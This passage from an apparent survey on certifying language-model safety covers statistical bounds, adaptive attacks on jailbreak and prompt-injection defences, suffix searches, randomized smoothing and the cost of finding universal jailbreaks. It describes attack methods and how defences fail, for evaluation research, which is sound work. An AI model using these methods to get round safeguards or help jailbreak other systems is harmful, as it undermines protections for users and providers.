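4. Count the conversation as safe only if the judge finds all three answers safe.

Changing a few lines of the program makes the attacker adaptive. The program moves to a question more similar to the attacker's goal if the model complies, and to a less similar one if the model refuses. Later questions within a conversation depend on earlier answers, but the conversations are still drawn independently, so the Clopper-Pearson interval remains valid. A stated distribution can therefore include an attacker who reacts to the model, as long as the tester writes down the rule the attacker follows.

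Lumos runs every draw from the same starting state. It also requires that outside tools, including the judge, keep no memory between draws and do not change during the test. A commercial model used as a judge may not stay the same, because its provider may update it halfway through.

Lumos tested two models that answer questions about images, Llava 1.5 7B and Qwen2-VL 7B. A driving simulator produced 200 road scenes for each combination of question and weather. The ranges are 95% confidence bounds on the probability of a correct answer.

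| Question | Model | Clear weather | Hard rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Does the car need to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Does the car need to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

The drop in Qwen2-VL's success rate in the rain is far too large to be a sampling accident. The researchers describe its answers as unsafe, but the correct answer to the question about turning was always "yes", so the model failed only when it didn't endorse a possible turn. In the example they show, it advised against turning because visibility was poor. The confidence interval shows that the model rarely gave the expected answer, but not whether such caution is dangerous, which depends on how success is defined. Llava's failures to stop for a visible barrier in clear weather are more clearly hazardous.

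### Proving that harmful answers exist

If no sampled answer is harmful, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is zero, because a model that never gives harmful answers could have produced the same sample. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., July 2026) obtains a positive lower bound by searching for harmful answers instead of waiting for them to appear. The method applies to a fixed prompt *x*, so it bounds the elicitation probability *q*.

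All possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the probability of that answer. If a search finds a set *F* of different harmful answers, then

$$\sum_{y\in F}P(y\mid x)\;\le\;q.$$

As long as the judge is right, the inequality holds however the search chose its branches, because any harmful answers it missed could only add to the true total. A poor search makes the bound weaker. The bound has no confidence level because it doesn't depend on a random sample.

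Nazeri and colleagues guide the search with the model's activations. They use an unrestricted model to generate 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt, and take the difference between the two groups' average activations as a "harmful direction". The search repeatedly extends the partial answer that best combines a high probability with activations in that direction. When the judge marks a partial answer as harmful, the search adds that answer's probability to the bound and stops extending it. This assumes that a harmful partial answer stays harmful however it continues. The search uses the second half of its computing budget to extend promising partial answers with their most likely next tokens.

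The experiments covered Phi-4 and two Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters on a few harmful requests, mostly using a list of forbidden words as the judge. Each run had a budget of 1,000 tokens. The rows below show selected results at different temperatures. The sampling bounds are 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals.

| Model and request | Temperature | Bounds from sampling | Lower bound from the search |
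|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosives | 0.8 | 0 to 4.9% | $6\times10^{-7}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explosives | 0.2 | 0 to 8.6% | $8\times10^{-40}$ |
| Phi-4, explosives | 1.0 | 0 to 26.4% | $2\times10^{-14}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hacking | 1.0 | 2.7% to 23.5% | $6\times10^{-16}$ |

A lower bound of $6\times10^{-7}$ matters in practice, because if people sent that prompt a billion times, we would expect at least 600 answers that the judge counts as harmful. The bound of $8\times10^{-40}$ shows only that the probability is not zero, which is true of almost any string a language model could write.

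The bounds are also very loose. In the first row, the true probability could be anywhere from less than one in a million to nearly 5%. Searching can also do far worse than sampling when harmful answers are common. In the last row, one sampled answer in ten was harmful, so sampling gave a lower bound about 50 trillion times higher than searching did. The search had found only a few of the many ways to write a harmful answer.

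Each experiment, including all the temperatures and other settings, took about an hour on one Nvidia H100 processor. Nazeri and colleagues gave sampling the same number of tokens as the search, but 1,000 tokens make up ten to a hundred answers. In an hour on that processor, a tester could sample far more answers from models of this size and obtain a much lower upper bound. The search is therefore most useful as a supplement to a large sample that contained no harmful answers. It also returns harmful answers that a developer can use in training. In one case it found an odd opening token. The model seldom chose this token, but gave harmful answers after it.

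### Bounds over prompts and answers together

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that a lower bound on the probability of failure can prove that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Their program computes both a lower and an upper bound. It starts with all possible answers unresolved and repeatedly takes the most likely unresolved one. If that answer is incomplete, the program runs the model once to split that answer's probability among the possible next tokens. If it is complete, the judge decides whether it is acceptable.

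At any point in the search, the probability of an acceptable answer is at least the total probability of the answers judged acceptable, and at most one minus the total probability of those judged unacceptable. If these totals are 30% and 20%, the true probability lies between 30% and 80%. Further search can only narrow this range. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other search order can resolve every answer above a given probability with fewer runs of the model. Long free-form answers remain difficult because even the most likely one may have a tiny probability, so most of the total probability can stay unresolved.

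The BEAVER paper tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic text. A prompt counted as risky if the probability of an unacceptable answer was above a set limit. With the same budget, BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as a sampling-based method did.

A tester can turn such results for individual prompts into a guarantee about a distribution by drawing prompts at random, bounding the risk of each, and calculating a confidence interval for the share that are risky. For Wadhwa and colleagues' distributions of adversarial contexts, this share was at least 42% for every model and task, with 95% confidence. The confidence level accounts only for the random choice of prompts, because the bounds for each prompt are exact.

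Lumos combined the two steps slightly differently, by averaging BEAVER's bounds over 50 random prompts and adding a margin for sampling error. The prompts put jailbreak mixtures before requests that could draw out a private email address. Averaged over ten such distributions, the bounds on the probability that Qwen3 4B would keep the address private were 52% and 76%, so the model leaked it at least 24% of the time. Sampling one answer per prompt with the model's default settings instead gave an interval of 94% to 99% for the same probability.

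These intervals probably differ because they describe different sampling settings. Under the same settings, one random answer per prompt should leak as often, on average, as the full set of answers. BEAVER uses the model's raw probabilities, which correspond to a temperature of 1, while default settings often favour more likely tokens. A user who can change the settings could therefore make the model leak much more often than the second interval suggests.

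### Whether a certificate gives false comfort

A certificate applies to one attack distribution, one judge, one model version and one set of sampling settings. A developer who retrains the model has to test it again, and users of a commercial service may not know when the model has been retrained. The judge also needs careful checking. Chaudhary and colleagues' detector for gender bias agreed with people only 76% of the time, and refusals counted as unbiased. Methods that account for judge error still rely on human labels. Rodrigues warns that "statistical validity should not be conflated with objective moral correctness", and that certificates in high-stakes settings need other safeguards too.

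The most serious objection is that the bound depends on the choice of distribution. A developer could certify a model on random tokens, where all five models in the gender-bias table look nearly perfect, and report the result with 95% confidence. That confidence accounts only for sampling error within the chosen distribution. Mistral 7B gave unbiased answers at least 92% of the time with random tokens, but at most 42% of the time with mixtures of jailbreaks.

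Even a distribution built from real jailbreaks can make a model look more robust than it is. On prompts about racial stereotypes, Vicuna 13B's bounds on the probability of an unbiased answer averaged 92–100% under the mixtures, yet it gave unbiased answers only 76.2% of the time when the main jailbreak was unaltered. The random changes had apparently made the jailbreak less effective. An attacker who copied the original from the internet would have succeeded more often than the bounds suggested. Chaudhary and colleagues say that their certificates describe average behaviour, and a guarantee against every attack in a set requires other methods.

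By Rajput and Subramanyam's limit, if the tester's distribution leaves out 5% of real attacks and those attacks always succeed, the real success rate could be about 5.3% despite a certified bound of 0.3%.

Defenders of certification can reply that every attack success rate depends on some choice of attacks, and that certification at least requires the tester to write that choice down. A critic can then object to a particular weight, change it and run the test again. Lumos makes this easier because the distribution is a short program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct programs for all the tests in the paper from plain descriptions, though the researchers had to refine some descriptions up to three times. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish certified risk rates with their models, so that a company adopting a model can recompute the rate for the prompts it expects to receive.

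This is a good argument for preferring certificates to success rates with no stated distribution, but it holds only if outsiders can see the program and run the model. Even then, the chosen distribution may not resemble real attacks, and a reader who sees only "below 0.3% with 95% confidence" is likely to mistake it for a claim about real attackers.

The objection is much weaker when a certificate shows that a model is bad. If easily generated random prefixes produce biased answers most of the time, an attacker can use the same prefixes and succeed at least as often. A low failure rate on those prefixes doesn't limit an attacker's success rate, because the attacker can use something else.

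## Checking the estimate against an attacker who adapts

Real attackers read the model's answers and change what they try next. Webb and colleagues conceded that, for images, an effective adversary may find failures even when their total probability is practically zero. Language models routinely face such adversaries, so a low measured probability of failure may be a poor guide to how hard the model is to break.

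### Equal probabilities, unequal searches

Suppose an attacker builds a prompt from 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include a particular phrase. There are $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million. Models A and B each comply with exactly one, so a random combination succeeds against each model about once in a million attempts.

Model A's answers become slightly more helpful with each correct choice. An attacker can change one choice at a time, keep the changes that help, and reach the working combination in at most 21 queries. Model B gives the same refusal to every combination except the working one, so the attacker must guess and needs about 524,000 queries on average.

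A tester who samples combinations at random and records only successes can't tell these models apart, however large the sample, because the models differ in their answers to failed attacks. Model A is easy to attack because an attacker can use those answers to work out which direction to go in. The splitting method for rare failures in images relies on the same kind of graded signal.

Attackers can also choose which requests to make. When Zhang and colleagues combined several attack techniques, some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, so an attacker who would accept any of several harmful answers can concentrate on those requests.

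### Published defences under fitted attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defences that change how the prompt presents the user's task, up from as little as 1% for a benchmark's fixed attacks. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, success rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard held up best of four filters that screen for attacks, but attacks on it still succeeded 71% of the time. Knowing how a defence worked helped attackers but was not essential. Attacks on MELON, another defence, succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of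 the time with full knowledge.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while every case was broken by at least one participant. A single attacker would probably do worse than the group, which needed only one success per case.

The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge error can't explain the increases. But they chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence, used different benchmarks for different defences, and assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. The figures therefore show that the defences can fail, but not which defence is strongest or how much work an attack would take.

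The benchmark contained almost nothing like the attacks that worked. If its prompts succeed against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time and the fitted prompts succeed 96% of the time, then by the limit that Rajput and Subramanyam derived, a tester would have to move at least 94% of the weight to turn one distribution into the other.

A fixed set of attacks is especially misleading when developers have used similar attacks to design the defence. A low attack success rate may then show only that the defence fits the known examples. Nasr and colleagues write that defences with near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

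### An upper bound from stronger attacks

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tries to bound worst-case robustness from above and below. As with images, an attack gives only an upper bound.

They used 50 requests from AdvBench and searched for a 20-token suffix that would make the model comply. In one test, they searched against the undefended model and then tried the suffix on the defended one. In the other, they searched against the whole defended system. The table shows the share of requests that Llama 3 8B still refused.

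| Defence | Search against the undefended model | Search against the defended system |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 100% | 0% |
| Reminder to behave safely | 98% | 0% |
| Automatically optimized safety text | 100% | 0% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 100% | 82% |
| Random masking of tokens | 100% | 80% |

The first four defences are deterministic, so they treat the same prompt the same way every time. Across three models, the refusal rate under these defences fell to 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and defence, and to 2% in the other. A tester who only reused suffixes from the undefended model would have called all four defences nearly perfect.

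These refusal rates come from searching the answers for ten fixed phrases, a method that can count nonsense as a successful attack. A refusal rate of 0% therefore shows that the defences no longer produced the refusals that had made them look strong, but not that every answer was harmful.

Small mistakes in the search can make a weak defence look robust. Against the perplexity filter, a search of 100 steps succeeded on 88% of requests. When Chen and colleagues left the filter out of the search, success fell to 8%. When the software split the finished prompt into slightly different tokens from those used in the search, success fell to 9.3%. Either mistake would have led a tester to report robustness above 90%. With up to 500 steps and neither mistake, the attack succeeded on 99.3% of requests.

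The random defences appear much stronger, with refusal rates between 62% and 88% across the three models. Chen and colleagues regard these rates as loose upper bounds, because randomness makes it hard to detect which changes help during a search. They argue that 20 tokens should be enough to change a safety detector's output, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. That example is weak, since such a suffix makes the request harmless and letting it through would be correct. Still, a failed search is poor evidence of robustness when randomness is known to hinder searching, so these defences also need a lower bound.

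### Randomized smoothing for text

Randomized smoothing provides a lower bound by having the defender add the noise. Chen and colleagues apply it to a detector that decides whether a prompt is harmful. In the simplest version, the defender does the following:

1. Make many copies of the prompt, and in each copy mask every token independently with probability β.
2. Have another model repair each copy, and run the detector on the result.
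3. Block the prompt if the share of copies that the detector calls harmful is at least a threshold τ.

Let *g*(*x*) be the probability that the detector calls a random copy of the harmful prompt *x* harmful. Suppose an attacker replaces *d* tokens to make *x′*. With probability $\beta^d$, the noise masks all *d* of those positions, and the copies of *x* and *x′* then look exactly alike. The detector can behave differently only on the remaining copies, which have a total probability of $1-\beta^d$. Even if it called every one of those harmless for *x′*,

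$$g(x')\;\ge\;g(x)-(1-\beta^d).$$

If β is 0.25 and the attacker changes three tokens, the noise hides all three changes in 1.56% of copies. If the detector flags 99.5% of the copies of the original prompt, it must flag at least 99.5% − 98.44%, or 1.06%, of the copies of the altered one. If the threshold for blocking is below 1.06%, the defence blocks the altered prompt whichever three tokens the attacker changes.

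The defender estimates *g*(*x*) by sampling and uses a Clopper-Pearson lower bound in place of the exact value. This gives a worst-case guarantee from a probability over random perturbations, because the defender controls the noise and the noise is the same for every attacker. A failure rate measured on attacks the tester chose does not give such a guarantee.

The guarantees cover few changes. For short AdvBench requests and a GPT-4o-based detector, Chen and colleagues could certify an average of 2.00 replaced tokens with masking and 2.02 with random replacement. Larger numbers would make little sense for such short prompts, because they estimated by hand that an attacker could change 2.12 tokens on average before the next change might remove the harmful meaning altogether.

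In a second test, they added padding to the end of each prompt and applied the noise to everything after the first ten tokens. For a detector based on Llama 3 8B, they certified robustness to an average of 6.57 replaced tokens with masking and 6.41 with random replacement. These figures count replacements anywhere in the noisy region, which includes part of the original request. They do not mean that it is safe to let an attacker append six tokens, and neither test covers insertions or deletions.

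The guarantees also depend on a threshold of 0.0046%, which means the defence must block a prompt if the detector flags about one in 22,000 of its copies. To apply this threshold reliably, the defence would have to check tens of thousands of copies of every prompt, and it would block a harmless prompt if the detector wrongly flagged even that small a share of its copies. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts but did not separately measure how often it causes false alarms.

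The guarantee disappears quickly as the threshold rises. In one set of tests with masking and β = 0.1, the average number of certified replacements fell from 1.64 at the standard threshold to 0.89 at 1% and zero at 10%. The formula gives zero at 10% because the noise hides a single changed token in only 10% of copies, so no guarantee at that noise level can exceed 10%.

Chen and colleagues used a million samples per prompt. The full set of certificates, with 50 prompts for each combination of detector and noise, took about two weeks on eight Nvidia H800 processors. In the masking test, 10,000 samples per prompt would have reduced the average from 1.64 replacements to 1.39.

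The lower bound for these detectors therefore holds, but only over a very small set of perturbations. A role-play jailbreak may change or add hundreds of tokens, which puts it far outside any of the certified sets. The guarantee also covers only whether the detector blocks the prompt, not whether the model's answer is safe.

### Attack success and computing power

A tester can measure how success grows with the attacker's effort, instead of asking whether any attack succeeds. The result is the average success rate under the attack distribution if the attacker makes a single random attempt, and the worst case if the attacker has unlimited effort and a perfect search. Most real attackers fall between the two.

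Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured effort as computing power. They studied two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. In most tests, they turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, then attacked them by adding tokens to the text. In one other test, they tried to make chat models answer harmful questions.

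Attack success rose smoothly with the computing power the attacker used. The effect of model size was less consistent. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On harmful questions, larger models were consistently more robust, which Howe and colleagues attribute to those models' safety training.

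They then trained the classifiers on attacked examples. On several tasks, five rounds of this training reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%. But at every model size they studied, an attacker could keep the same success rate by increasing computing power more slowly than the defender did, so attacks would succeed more often if both sides doubled their computing power.

The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders of large enough models might have the advantage, but they are extrapolating from classifiers with up to about 12 billion parameters. Models trained against tokens added at the end of a text also did not reliably resist tokens added at the beginning, whatever their size.

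### Attack success and queries

Computation is a poor measure of an attacker's effort against commercial models, because outsiders don't know how much each answer takes. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts queries to the target model instead. Every attack on a closed model has to make queries, anyone can count them, and providers limit them. Providers may also suspend accounts that repeatedly send harmful prompts.

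One study gave 11 attacks the same limit of 100 queries per request and recorded success after each query. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses another model to search for prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 queries, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the text. Within 100 queries, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. TAP is therefore the bigger threat to a provider that blocks users after a few suspicious prompts, but both are serious threats to one that allows 100 attempts.

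Queries are only part of an attacker's effort, however. The ReNeLLM attack needed the fewest, averaging 3.9 per request across five target models, and succeeded on 98.7% of requests. It saves queries by having its own model rewrite a prompt repeatedly before sending it to the target. He et al. therefore counted calls to the attacker's model separately, and found that no attack driven by a language model was the most efficient by both measures. Their own attack, which combines existing methods, succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 queries, with about seven calls to the attacker's model per request.

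### Attack success and money

A price can combine these costs. For the AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues estimated what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works on at least 75% of the requests in some area of misuse. Their imagined attacker tries random combinations of known techniques. Each candidate gets a quick test on 8 requests, and the attacker drops it if fewer than half succeed. Survivors get a full test on 103 requests. Roughly,

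$$\text{cost}\approx\text{price per query}\times\text{queries per candidate}\times\text{candidates tried before one works}.$$

A further factor raises the estimate when the successful candidates are nearly identical, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

The result was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026. These prices assume that the attacker already has the researchers' software, and they depend on how sensibly the attacker spends. Without the quick test, the price of a chemical weapons jailbreak on Grok 4.5 would rise from $102 to $719, and the price of a cyberattack jailbreak on Gemini 3.1 Pro would rise from $581 to about $6,200. The prices changed across the settings that Timm and colleagues varied, but the ranking of the models did not.

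Errors by the automatic judges probably make the prices too high. Compared with human labels, the judges missed 23.6% of successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on 69% and would not count as universal.

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they give a lower limit of $14,200 on the cost of finding one. If none of *n* random candidates works, the 95% upper bound on the share that work is about 3/*n*, so an attacker should expect to try at least *n*/3 candidates. The limit grows in proportion to the number of candidates tested, and it holds only for an attacker who draws at random from the same pool.

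Universal jailbreaks were at least 12 times as common among an experienced tester's combinations as among random ones, so skill can greatly reduce the effort of finding one. The study also left out attacks that search by querying the target repeatedly, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. An attacker who adapts could therefore spend less than the $14,200.

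### When a fixed distribution is good enough

The best argument for measuring success under a fixed distribution is that the worst case often fails to separate models. Under the strongest attack that Chen and colleagues used, Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B all refused 0% of requests when they had no extra defence. They refused 0%, 48% and 34% under an ordinary version of the suffix attack GCG, and 4%, 80% and 84% under another attack, AutoDAN. Vicuna was much easier to break under both weaker attacks. The order of the two Llama models changed between those two attacks, but 50 requests are too few to settle differences of this size.

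Rankings can also carry over from random attacks to skilled ones, as they did in tests by Timm and colleagues. In such cases, a developer could reasonably use random sampling to decide which safeguards to repair first.

But a ranking of models from one family of attacks may not hold for another. In tests by He and colleagues, random text changes succeeded on 96.0% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 54.5% of requests to GPT-4o within 100 queries. CipherChat, a set of five fixed templates that encode requests, succeeded on 84.5% for Llama and 96.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o looks far more robust than Llama in the first test and less robust in the second. The judge may have misread some encoded answers, but a more capable model may also be better at following the encoding.

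Rankings are least reliable when a developer has built a defence around the attacks in the test. MetaSecAlign would have ranked near the top on its benchmark, where only 2% of attacks succeeded, but it offered almost no protection against an attack fitted to it. A fixed distribution also can't rank models that never fail on it. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no failures in either of Timm and colleagues' samples, but one might still be much easier to break by searching for attacks.

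Another argument for distributional measures is that few attackers can search without limit. In the example with 20 choices, suppose the provider blocks an attacker after 10 queries. The attacker has about a 0.05% chance of breaking model A and a 0.001% chance of breaking model B, so both are fairly safe. With 1,000 queries, the attacker is certain to break model A but has only a 0.1% chance with model B. A low probability under random attacks is therefore reassuring when attackers get few attempts and learn little from each one. It is much less reassuring when they can open new accounts and continue where they stopped, or practise on a similar model they run themselves.

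Attackers also share what they find. Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from research papers, public code and online forums. They adapted most of these techniques because providers tend to block prompts that circulate widely. Until a provider blocks a universal jailbreak, someone who copies it can succeed on the first attempt, even if finding it took another person thousands of queries.
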